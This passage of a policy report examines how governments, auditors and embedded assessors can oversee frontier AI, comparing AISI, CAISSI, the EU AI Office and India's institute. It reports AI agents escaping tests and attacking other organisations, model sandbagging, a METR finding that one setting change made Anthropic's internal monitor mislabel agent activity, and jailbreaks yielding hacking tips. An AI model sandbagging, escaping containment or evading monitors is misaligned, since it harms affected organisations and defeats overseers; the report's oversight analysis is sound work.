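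It is also doubtful whether platforms can verify users' declarations, as India requires. If an uploader lies and the file has no mark, the platform has to recognise AI-made content from its appearance alone. In 2026, the experts who drafted the EU code found this kind of forensic detection too immature to meet the AI Act's requirements. China's platforms face the same difficulty, but they can label such content as suspected AI-made content. The Indian government has introduced its own detection tools, Saakshya and AI Vishleshak, according to IANS' *India Cracks Down on Deepfakes* (2026). Published error rates for these tools, on recent fakes that their developers had not seen, would show whether the duty is realistic.

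Regulators still have a reasonable case for acting before all the evidence is in. Marks cost companies fairly little and help honest users and researchers, and platforms can't display information that generators never record. These reasons support a marking requirement with regular testing, but they don't justify telling the public that unmarked content is probably real.

### Deceptions that marks cannot reach

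Labels and watermarks work best when the creator doesn't mind them. Someone who posts an AI-made joke video will probably leave them in place, and strangers who see the label will be less likely to think the video is real. A fraudster has good reason to remove them or choose a tool that never adds them. The EU's marking duty covers open-source AI systems, but not models released as separate components. A fraudster can download such a model and run it without a watermark. Even where the law requires a watermark, a user who controls the software may be able to switch it off.

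The EU's duty to disclose deepfakes also doesn't apply to private individuals who make them for personal, non-professional reasons, even if they post them on social media. The tool they use must still add a hidden mark, but viewers will see a label only if the platform checks for the mark and adds one. The AI Act does not require this of a platform that only hosts the video.

Many deceptions involve no AI-made content. A genuine video of a flood in one country can cause panic if someone claims that it shows another, and a person can write a false news story without AI. Bontcheva and colleagues point out that labels show where content came from, not whether it is trustworthy. A charity's accurate AI-made diagram would therefore get a label even though the misleading flood video would not.

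The opposite problem is a genuine recording that people dismiss as fake. Marks on AI-made content offer little help here, because a recording without a mark could still be fake. Signed metadata from cameras and news organisations could help more, because it gives evidence of where a recording came from. MeitY's Guidelines recommend that the proposed standards committee focus on certifying information as genuine. This approach is promising, although a camera can also sign a photograph of a screen that shows a fake.

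A sexual deepfake can humiliate the person it depicts even when it is labelled and nobody believes it, so governments have turned to other measures. Since 2 December 2026 the EU has banned AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). India gives platforms two hours to act on complaints about such images. These measures fit the harm much better than labels do, but Singh warns that short removal deadlines leave little time for human review, so platforms may rely on automated systems that also take down satire and other lawful speech.

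## What access, staff and powers do government bodies have?

An inspector can make a few videos with a video generator to check whether it labels them. Finding out what a chatbot could do if its filter failed is harder, because the inspector needs a version without the filter, and for a closed model only the developer can supply one. A government body can therefore judge many safeguards only if the developer cooperates, whether by choice or because the law requires it.

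### What each level of access shows

At the lowest level of access, assessors use the product as any customer would. GAO did this in its covert tests. Such access is enough to prove that a safeguard fails, and the developer need not know about the test. But limits on how many requests one customer can make may leave assessors with too few results for firm conclusions (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026, *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*).

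A developer can give assessors a version of its model without refusal training or classifiers, so that they can test the model with and without these safeguards.

Details of the safeguards, such as each classifier's error rates and its verdict on each request, help assessors interpret their test results. Assessors who have only the finished product can't tell which layer produced a refusal. Seeing the verdicts also lets them check whether the layers tend to miss the same attacks.

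Logs and internal documents show what the developer did. For example, no test of OpenAI's models would have revealed that the company had left its reasoning monitors off during the July evaluation. Full test reports also let an assessor check whether a company published only its best runs. Developers sometimes offer a statement instead of these records. In one evaluation, OpenAI told METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's results, but an assessor can't verify this without seeing those results.

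The deepest access gives assessors the model's weights, or tools that provide the same control, so they can train the model further and examine or change its activations. In AISI's sandbagging experiment, further training was the most dependable way to restore hidden abilities, so an assessor who can't do it has less reason to trust a low score. Charnock and colleagues cite studies in which such methods uncovered dangerous abilities that question-and-answer testing had missed.

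Even partial access to a model's internals can be valuable. A model gives every possible next token a probability, and an assessor who can see these probabilities can calculate the chance of a complete answer by multiplying those of its tokens. If a dangerous answer is 200 tokens long and the model gives each token a 95% probability, the chance of that exact answer is 0.95²⁰⁰, or about one in 28,500. An assessor who could only collect answers would have a 97% chance of never seeing it in 1,000 attempts. This calculation covers one wording, so the chance of getting the same information in any wording is higher.

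Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels. At AL1, assessors can question the model and get minimal information about it, which might be enough for a minor update. AL2 adds partial access to the internals and substantial information, and might suit a release with a large jump in ability. AL3 gives full access to the internals and comprehensive information. They suggest AL3 for cases such as when the release decision depends on the result. By that standard, a regulator with the power to block a release would often need AL3.

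Deeper access also creates risks. A leaked description of a classifier helps attackers defeat it, and nobody can recall stolen weights. The developer can reduce these risks by keeping the weights on its own servers and giving assessors a restricted interface, or by having assessors work at its offices. But the developer might then be able to watch the tests, so a regulator would have to stop it from learning the questions and preparing the model for them.

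Assessors also need time. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, but outside testers had about a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. A week is enough to run existing tests, but rarely enough to design new ones or repeat those that went wrong.

### Four government bodies compared

| | AISI (UK) | CAISSI (US) | AI Office (EU) | AI Safety Institute (India) |
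|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | About 100 | Roughly 30 | About 145, with 35 to 38 on the most capable models | No clear public figure |
| Budget | About £66 million a year; another £120 million announced in October 2026 | $10 million a year, plus a loan | Part of the European Commission's budget | No clear public figure |
| Pay | Recruits partly from technology companies | Hard to match private pay | Rigid EU scales, hard to match private pay | No clear public figure |
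| Access to models | Voluntary, often before release | Voluntary, often before release and with safeguards reduced or removed | Can demand it | No clear public arrangement |
| Legal power over developers | None | None | Can order changes, restrict market access and fine | Advises; sector regulators enforce |

The AISI staff figure is from The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, published in May, and the yearly budget is from Mint's *AI oversight*. CAISSI's full name is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported in July that AISI had more than three times as many staff as CAISSI, which implies about 30 people at CAISSI. It also put AISI's funding at almost six times CAISSI's, while AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* puts it at about eight times. Most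 of the difference arises because only Transformer counts a $10 million loan, spread over two years.

The EU's total of 145 staff is misleading because most people at the AI Office do work other than supervising the most capable models. Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis*, a Swedish news report, estimates that about 35 people do this supervision and that it will probably need more than 150. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) gives a figure of 38 and describes them as additional staff.

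Public information about India's institute is much thinner. On paper it resembles AISI more than the AI Office, since it has no enforcement powers.

### Expertise in one place, legal power in another

AISI has built technical expertise. According to The New York Times, its staff come from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, and its red team took about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot. In April, AISI was the only government body outside the US with access to Claude Mythos, and it published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. Transformer notes that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that CAISSI found.

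That comparison may be unfair to CAISSI, which does some of its work in secret. In May, when it was still called CAISI, it announced that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, and that its agreements with developers allowed classified testing. But neither body can make a developer hand over a model, repair a fault or delay a release.

The AI Office has the opposite problem. Its unit supervising the most capable models had no permanent head from mid-2024 to the end of 2025, according to tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, a Croatian report based on one by Politico. The new head, Matthieu Delescluse, has a doctorate in neuroscience and long experience as an EU official, but no direct experience in AI safety. The Office can get advice from a panel of independent scientists and could pay outside testers, but it would still need enough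 experts of its own to choose those testers and check their work.

Testers can work in the same department as enforcers and still have little say in its decisions. CAISSI is part of the US Commerce Department, which imposed the export controls on Fable 5 in June. CAISSI appears to have tested the model a few days earlier, but Transformer found that its evaluations had little influence on the decision. AISI has no more legal power than CAISSI, but it works closely with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, and AISI's chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI.

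A law that gave AISI a right to demand access, but left orders and fines to a regulator, would close the most obvious gap in the British arrangement. Developers might become less open with AISI if anything they told it could lead to a fine, so the law would also have to specify which findings AISI must pass on to the regulator.

### The dispute over British access

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to a limited group of approved organisations. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reports that Anthropic left AISI out of its pre-release testing for the first time.

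A possible explanation emerged on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back new models from British testers until the US had reviewed them (Reuters, *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*). The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and a senior official said it was standard policy for new frontier models (Mint, *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*). A British official confirmed the report (Bloomberg, *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*).

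The White House wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models. This is reasonable, since a model that can find flaws in widely used software is dangerous until those flaws are repaired. But even a short delay can leave AISI no time to test a model before release. If a developer allows one week for outside testing and the US review takes the whole week, AISI gets the model no earlier than the developer's customers do.

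AISI kept some access. Its director, Henry de Zoete, had told a parliamentary committee earlier in September that it could still test some of the world's most capable models early, and that it had done so with GPT-6 Astra.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The next day Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. According to The Indian Express, the announcement did not list all the models, so it was unclear from the announcement whether AISI had received Mythos 5.1. Narayan was confident about future access but said that a country reliant on others' technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

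AISI's skills stayed the same throughout the dispute, but a foreign government changed its policy, and an agreement between AISI and a company could not bind that government. India's institute would face the same risk with any American model.

### What the European Commission can do

The Commission depends less on companies' goodwill because, since 2 August 2026, it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, mainly through the AI Office. It normally starts with a request for information. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, what the company must supply and by when, and the possible fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself. AP reports that the Commission can also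 interview a company's staff during an investigation and has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers.

If the Commission has serious and well-founded concerns about a systemic risk, it can also demand more safeguards, or order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The AI Act uses "systemic risk" for dangers such as biological attacks, cyberattacks and loss of control, which differs from MeitY's use of the term. A company that withholds information, refuses access or ignores an order risks the same maximum fine as one that breaks the marking rules. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, that would be 3% of turnover, or €600 million.

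The Office can demand access, so it doesn't have AISI's main weakness, but it still has to know what to ask for. A developer could offer an ordinary account and call that access to the model. Officials will find it hard to insist on more if they can't explain why the test requires fine-tuning or a version without classifiers.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests in late August, less than four weeks after gaining its powers. In some, it asked developers about the security of their models, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. It sent others to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. The office's team is small, and judging the answers takes much more expertise than writing the questions.

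### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

In October the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents in which their agents escaped from tests and attacked other organisations. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, published on 4 December, the Commission plans to open formal proceedings against both companies as early as that month but may wait until January. The Commission has confirmed only that it sent requests for information and is assessing the replies.

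The AI Act may not cover the agents' escape, because it happened during tests and the Act has exemptions for research. Some lawyers argue that the Act's rules for models cover only those already on the market. A Commission official replied that the EU would not apply the rules during testing, but that they would apply once a model left the test environment and affected the EU market, according to the Italian news report *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* (Punto Informatico).

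On that reading, the Commission could act against poor containment only after the containment had failed. If two companies ran equally careless tests, it could act only against the one whose agents happened to escape. Bloomberg's sources suggest a different argument, that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. If the courts accepted that argument, the Commission would have better grounds for examining how a company prepares a test before anything goes wrong.

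The Commission must also be willing to use its powers. President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, and Bloomberg expects the proceedings to add to the tension.

### A regulator without an AI mandate

The US has no federal law like the AI Act, but its consumer protection agency, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), has opened an inquiry under its ordinary powers. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that the agency sent both companies subpoenas in October. Each subpoena is more than 50 pages long and covers security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*. The FTC also plans to have senior executives testify under oath.

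The FTC can sue companies over unfair or deceptive practices. To prove deception, it compares what a company told customers with what happened. If a developer advertised that its agents can't leave their sandbox, and its own logs showed that they had, the FTC would have a case without having to decide how secure a sandbox should be. But a developer that promised nothing would be harder to sue, so this approach could encourage companies to say less about their safeguards.

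The FTC's authority over unfair practices could reach further. The FTC has used it against companies that failed to take reasonable measures to secure customers' data, and could try a similar argument against a company that failed to contain its AI agents. It would then have to show what reasonable containment looks like, which is the same technical question that AISI and the AI Office face.

The subpoenas can give the FTC internal documents that voluntary testers rarely see in full. But the subpoenas come after the harm, and the law protects consumers, while the victims of this summer's attacks were mostly companies and public bodies. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also sits on the White House's AI task force, which Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* describes as aimed more at American leadership in AI than at regulation.

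### Can governments keep up?

AP reports that the US government's ability to check AI systems independently has not kept pace with what the systems can do. Sayash Kapoor told AP that there is still no standard process for testing how safely agents act, even for a task as simple as booking a flight. A tester who checks only that the agent booked the right flight could miss a serious mistake it made along the way.

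AISI's record is good evidence that governments can do this work. With about 100 people, it has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested. The American problem looks more like a lack of money. CAISI received $10 million in each of the last three fiscal years, but Representative Jay Obernolte believes it needs closer to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The bill he sponsored to give CAISI a permanent legal basis would provide $20 million. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told lawmakers that the experts it needs could easily earn more in the private sector, and suggested recruiting them for limited "tours of duty".

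But AISI has mostly succeeded at finding faults, and a regulator also has to decide what to do about them. AISI was also slow to notice its own agents' misconduct this summer. Britain is now adding staff for that kind of problem. Its October budget included £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate incidents with rogue agents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments*.

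Slow hiring is especially harmful in this field because a body that plans its staffing around today's models will be out of date before the new staff arrive. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every 3.6 months, as METR estimates, it grows 32-fold in 18 months, about how long the EU's unit went without a permanent head.

Countries can share some of the work. The New York Times lists Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore among those with institutes similar to AISI. In November 2024, nine countries and the EU started an international network for such institutes to compare methods and test models together. AISI and CAISSI have a separate agreement to share research and testing.

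Sharing would help India in particular. A jailbreak that AISI finds in a chatbot will probably work on the same chatbot in Delhi, so India's institute could spend its time on what foreign testers are likely to miss, such as how the safeguards perform in Tamil or Hindi. It would still need to run some of its own tests on the shared findings, because a foreign partner may be unable to publish everything it knows. The autumn dispute also showed that the American government can interrupt the supply of models to everyone else.

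### The risk of capture

Capture happens when a public body starts to serve the companies it is supposed to check. AISI is exposed to this because it relies on developers to keep giving it models, and they could withhold the next one after a harsh report. Governments also accept other help from the companies. In the October budget, OpenAI and Anthropic offered Britain's new National AI Biosecurity Initiative up to £200 million in model credits and access, according to techUK's *Budget Bytes*. The initiative is separate from AISI, but such a gift may make the government less willing to annoy the companies.

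There is no clear sign that AISI has gone easy on developers. It has published results that embarrassed them, including some from its studies of cheating and simulated supply-chain attacks. But the public wouldn't know if AISI had decided not to request a test or had agreed to soften a finding.

Legal powers reduce regulators' dependence on developers but don't end it. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) quotes a Commission official who wants a "constructive dialogue" with developers. Dialogue may get information faster than a formal demand, but the Commission could also fall into the habit of never making formal demands.

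Politicians can also capture a technical body. In April the White House removed CAISSI's new director, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. According to Transformer, this was partly because of the White House's hostility towards Anthropic. In June the administration stopped CAISSI from publishing its assessments of models. AP reports that CAISSI's officials have since been told to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear this could lead to altered or muted findings, while others think that being closer to the president could bring CAISSI more influence and money. Companies still publish some of CAISSI's work. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that in October Scale AI published DualChem, a test of chemical risks that came out of its partnership with CAISSI.

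Legislators are the obvious check on both kinds of capture, but they need the technical body to answer them. In September Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons' Business and Trade Committee, complained to AISI's director that AISI had left a meeting request unconfirmed for almost two months. He added that AISI had then proposed a date when members would be unavailable (Byrne, 2026, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*).

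Governments could make pressure from developers easier to see by requiring the technical body to publish a short record of every test, stating which version of the model it received, how long it had access, and what it asked for but did not get. If a developer cut back AISI's access after a critical report, the next record would show it. The details of a jailbreak may have to stay secret for safety, but there is rarely a safety reason to withhold how many days testers had with a model.

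## Can auditors or standards bodies judge in the regulator's place?

CAISSI and the EU's supervisors of the most capable models have only a few dozen people each, too few to examine every safeguard, so they may have to rely on others' judgement. Private auditors could inspect developers, assessors could work inside them, standards bodies could write the tests, or governments could license private firms to act as regulators. Developers have already accepted part of this in a voluntary accord, which executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed at the White House on 29 September 2026. The accord includes a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

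### Private auditors

An audit involves more than running tests. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* explains that METR's early work on GPT-4 and Claude did not count as auditing because METR had signed confidentiality agreements, had no right to tell outsiders what it found, and had no formal assurance that its results would affect a release.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) say a real audit would require auditors to use confidential information to check a developer's safety and security claims and judge its practices against relevant standards. The auditors would also examine the whole company, because a correct finding about one product can mislead. A developer might submit its best-protected chatbot while its staff use a less restricted model, or loosen a filter after the auditors leave. Parts that are safe separately can also be dangerous together, and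 strong protection for the public service does little good if the model's weights are easy to steal.

The paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves. The costs are loose estimates.

| Level | Length | Main access | Cost | What it can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, some internal information | $300,000–$600,000 | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; any deliberate concealment |
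| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Partial access to model internals, safety documents, staff interviews | $1 million or more | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models and relevant records, continuous monitoring | Several million dollars a year | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, unannounced inspections | Several million dollars a year | Entirely new methods of evasion |

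Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones. The two highest levels are not yet feasible. Audits at the two lower levels are of limited use to a regulator that suspects dishonesty, because AAL-1 auditors mostly rely on what the company tells them and AAL-2 auditors assume that it isn't actively deceiving them.

Auditors can still reach conclusions that a developer dislikes. Anthropic argued in February 2026 that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR's *Review of Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), which drew on confidential material, found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this claim. A regulator could reasonably have asked Anthropic for a better argument, even though METR had not shown that the risk was high.

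From 2028, Illinois will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent compliance audits and publish summaries, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). But a developer could comply fully with its own safety policy even if that policy set a weak standard, so a favorable audit would not show that its safety measures were suitable.

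### Assessors inside companies

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving outside assessors much the same access as employees have. The assessors would usually work in the developer's offices, where they could test internal systems, question staff and read records. This arrangement is suited to assessing risks from the developer's own use of its models, which tests of the public product can't reveal.

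METR tried the approach at Anthropic in March 2026. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking the system that monitors Anthropic's internal agents. Changing a single setting made the system mislabel an agent's activity, so the monitors were much less likely to check it. METR considered the flaw very hard to spot without detailed knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

Charnock and colleagues want embedded assessments to begin with the monitoring of internal agents, the limits on what those agents can do, and the alignment of models throughout training and use. They recommend a continuous presence because internal systems change too quickly for occasional visits. Assessors would publish detailed reports at least every three months. The developer could remove sensitive information, but not findings that were merely embarrassing, and the assessors would say whether the cuts affected their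 conclusions. Serious unresolved problems would be reported to the company's board and, as the practice matures, to the government.

Other industries already use resident inspectors. The US nuclear regulator, for example, keeps at least two at every nuclear plant. But those inspectors work for the government and have a legal right of entry, while an AI developer can decline to renew an assessor's contract. Assessors who stay for years may also grow too sympathetic to the people they work beside. Charnock et al. suggest that the assessors' findings be reviewed by colleagues who work outside the developer's offices.

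Anthropic promised embedded assessments in September, and OpenAI soon did the same. On 15 October, Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. METR can publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*.

OpenAI's agreements of 16 November with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire are narrower. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that Apollo has four months, Transluce has six weeks, and METR's first assessment covers a single training run. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, though Apollo may disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something. thezvi welcomes the projects but argues that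 they give less access than OpenAI promised, and that none of them checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. A regulator would need that check before relying on OpenAI's description of its safeguards.

Dependence on the developer can affect even a critical report. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that METR and Redwood Research received a more complete set of transcripts on the Hugging Face break-in only on their last visit to OpenAI. They stood by their findings but acknowledged that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report.

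### When governments do the auditing themselves

Other industries have faced the same choice between public and private auditors. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) compared nine auditing regimes for high-risk industries, mostly in the United States. They divided each audit into three steps: designing the audit, collecting the evidence and judging the evidence.

Public bodies did more of this work when an accident could badly harm outsiders, the risks were uncertain, the information was sensitive, and companies' claims were expensive to check. They also did more in industries that a few companies dominated. In aviation, public bodies took a large part in all three steps. In radio device security, private auditors collected and judged the evidence under government supervision.

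Frontier AI resembles aviation on most of these points. Stein and colleagues therefore recommend that public bodies take part directly in safety-critical tests of models, especially those that require access to a model's internals. Private firms, supervised by public bodies, could audit companies' management and security and run tests that need only ordinary access. Even with this division, the US or the EU might need hundreds of public employees for auditing.

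The study is useful for deciding where to put scarce public experts, but it describes who performs audits and does not measure how well the audits work. Measuring this matters because heavy public involvement in aviation did not prevent a disastrous failure of delegated judgement.

### How the US aviation regulator relied on Boeing

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft designs in the United States, but it lets some of the manufacturers' employees approve work on its behalf. These employees know the aircraft well and can see the company's data, but they also depend on the company for their jobs.

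The FAA certified the first 737 MAX on 8 March 2017, according to the House Transportation Committee's *The Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2020). The design included MCAS, flight-control software that could push the aircraft's nose down automatically. Two of the aircraft crashed, killing 346 people, and regulators grounded the rest for 20 months.

In *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, the Department of Transportation's inspector general found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established certification process, but that the FAA's guidance did not deal adequately with new technology in an existing aircraft model. The inspector general also found that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash.

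An investigation by the House committee's Democratic majority staff was more critical of Boeing. In a simulator, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation, and called the result "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume pilots respond within four seconds. Boeing did not tell the FAA about this result, according to Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle*. Business Jet Traveler reports that in 2016 one of the employees acting for the FAA raised concerns inside Boeing, including about MCAS activating repeatedly. The employee did not pass these concerns on to the FAA, and Boeing did not change the design adequately.

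Someone with delegated authority had therefore noticed part of the problem, but the warning never reached the regulator. The FAA also didn't understand the system well enough to ask the right questions. Independent AI auditors would have more freedom than Boeing's employees, but a regulator that only checked whether the auditors had completed the agreed steps could make the same mistake.

Lost expertise is also hard to rebuild. Bloomberg's *Federal Aviation Safety Oversight Remains Weak, Vulnerable, Says Watchdog* (2021) reports that the FAA still struggled with limited engineering resources almost four years after it certified the aircraft. The agency accepted all 14 of the inspector general's recommendations, but a later audit found weaknesses in its oversight of Boeing's production, according to the Office of Senator Tammy Duckworth's *Duckworth Reacts to New Federal Report Detailing FAA's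 Boeing Oversight Failures*.

### Why Europe's AI standards were late

A standards body turns a broad legal duty into a procedure that companies can follow and inspectors can check. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can ask Europe's private standards organisations to write "harmonised standards". *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) explains that if a company meets such a standard, the authorities treat it as complying with the corresponding part of the law. So the engineers on a standards committee can end up deciding how much testing a vague legal requirement involves.

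The Commission asked two of these organisations, CEN and CENELEC, for standards in May 2023, about a year before the EU adopted the final law. Both missed the April 2025 deadline. Standards committees work by consensus, which takes time when companies and countries disagree. The committees also had to cover matters such as discrimination, which cannot be measured as simply as the strength of a cable, and testing methods that researchers were still developing.

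In 2026 the EU postponed its main duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to December 2027. It postponed the duties for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as machinery, to August 2028. The delay gives the committees more time but leaves people without the protection until then. The standards for marking AI-made content are also unfinished.

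For frontier models, a code of practice serves many of the purposes that a standard would. Brundage and colleagues note that it requires signatories to use independent outside evaluators if they can find qualified ones. That condition could excuse many companies, since probably only a few hundred people worldwide do such work full time.

Hadfield and Clark raise another objection, which more time would not resolve. They argue that many decisions about AI are choices between values, such as how much safety to give up for efficiency, and that industry bodies are not accountable to voters.

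### Licensed private regulators

Hadfield and Clark propose what they call regulatory markets. The government would set the required outcome, such as a maximum rate of fraudulent transactions, and license private regulators that could show their methods achieved it. Every company in the field would have to buy a licensed regulator's services. Unlike an auditor, a private regulator could write detailed rules and punish companies that broke them. Competition would reward regulators that found cheaper or more accurate methods, and a regulator could hold licences in several countries.

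Clark worked at Anthropic and Hadfield listed an affiliation with OpenAI, and the scheme would cover both companies. These ties don't make the proposal wrong, but they are a reason to look closely at who would choose the regulator. Companies might prefer the most lenient regulator, and competition would then lower standards unless the government noticed and withdrew that regulator's licence.

The government could quickly notice that a private regulator was lax if the harm were common. A bank handles so many transactions that a rise in fraud would soon show. Laxity is much harder to notice when the harm is a rare disaster. Suppose the clients of a lax private regulator cause one disaster every 20 years on average, while those of a strict one cause one every 80 years. The lax regulator still has about a 78% chance of a clean record over five years, compared with 94% for the strict one. A licensing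 authority would therefore have to judge the regulators' methods directly, which takes the same expertise it hoped to get from them. Hadfield and Clark accept that regulatory markets will not suit every circumstance.

### Independent researchers

Auditors and embedded assessors usually examine only what their agreement covers. Independent researchers can look elsewhere and have found serious weaknesses. But their tests can break a product's terms of use, so the researchers risk losing their accounts or being sued.

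A developer's permission doesn't always solve this. Suppose a researcher wants to test whether someone can split a harmful task among several accounts without being detected. If the developer gives the researcher special treatment, the test no longer shows how the developer's monitoring handles an ordinary customer. Brundage and colleagues recommend a legal safe harbour that would protect researchers only if they act in good faith and follow established practices.

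Researchers also need somewhere to send their findings. Developers differ in which reports they accept and how they respond. A researcher who finds a jailbreak that works on several companies' models may have to report it to each company, and the slowest can leave its users exposed after the others have fixed the problem. A technical body could run one confidential channel, pass each finding to every affected developer and set a deadline for a response. It would also learn which weaknesses recur.

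Developers' employees can also give warnings, but they may fear for their jobs. OpenAI dismissed three employees this autumn, and two of them believed it was because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI said the three had broken its rules on sensitive information, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Whichever account is right, other employees may now be more reluctant to talk to assessors.

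### Who should choose and pay the auditor?

An auditor that wants to keep a client has a reason to judge it leniently. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator is Faculty, which is owned by the consulting company Accenture. Anthropic pays for the work and also runs a joint business group with Accenture, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* in Tom's Guide. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded assessors should have no other significant business with the developers they assess.

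Refusing payment makes an evaluator only partly independent of developers. METR takes no money for its evaluations but accepts access and free use of models, according to its *Featured Research*. Like AISI, it therefore still depends on developers' goodwill.

Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose their financial ties, that lead auditors own no shares in the company, and that people wait before moving between auditors and developers. Auditors' pay should never depend on the result, and they should avoid relying heavily on one client. Other professions often cap one client's share of a firm's revenue at 10% or 15%, but frontier AI has few developers. An auditor that worked only for them would need at least seven clients paying equal fees to stay below 15%, so it would probably need other work too.

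A stronger remedy is to take the choice of auditor away from the company. Developers could pay a levy into a fund that the regulator uses to appoint auditors. Paying for audits need not be a serious obstacle, since a $1 million audit would cost 0.2% of the revenue of a company at the Illinois threshold. Brundage and colleagues also suggest that insurers could pay, because they lose money if they underestimate a risk. But an insurer mainly cares about losses it has to cover, and a catastrophe could cost far more than any policy would pay out. The paper recommends no single model, because there is little evidence on how well the alternatives work.

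The levy seems the best of these options for the most dangerous systems, provided the law also guarantees auditors access. Otherwise an auditor with secure funding could still spend its time negotiating for documents. The regulator would also become the auditor's main customer, so someone should check that it does not favour audit firms that tell it what it wants to hear. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" with power to withdraw accreditation, modelled on the US board that oversees companies' financial auditors.

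### What the regulator still has to know

In an example from Brundage and colleagues, an auditor reports that three weeks of testing found "no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks". An official without technical training could easily read this to mean that the system is safe. An experienced tester would first ask about elicitation, computing budgets and safeguards, because the result could be strong evidence or almost none, depending on the answers.

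A regulator therefore needs at least a small team that has run such tests itself, including people who can attack safeguards, check the security of an agent's sandbox and analyse error rates. The team would decide which risks and attackers each audit must cover, and look for what the auditors left out. Because there are so few frontier developers, it could also repeat a handful of tests from every audit instead of relying on occasional spot checks. Stein and colleagues advise AI safety institutes to carry out some audits themselves, partly to build this expertise.

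The regulator also needs to hear about doubts that don't appear in the final report. The law could require auditors to report serious concerns directly to the regulator, and protect employees who do the same. Such a law would have required the Boeing employee who questioned MCAS in 2016 to tell the FAA, although the FAA would still have needed engineers who understood the warning.

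## How can the law require safeguards that are hard to measure?

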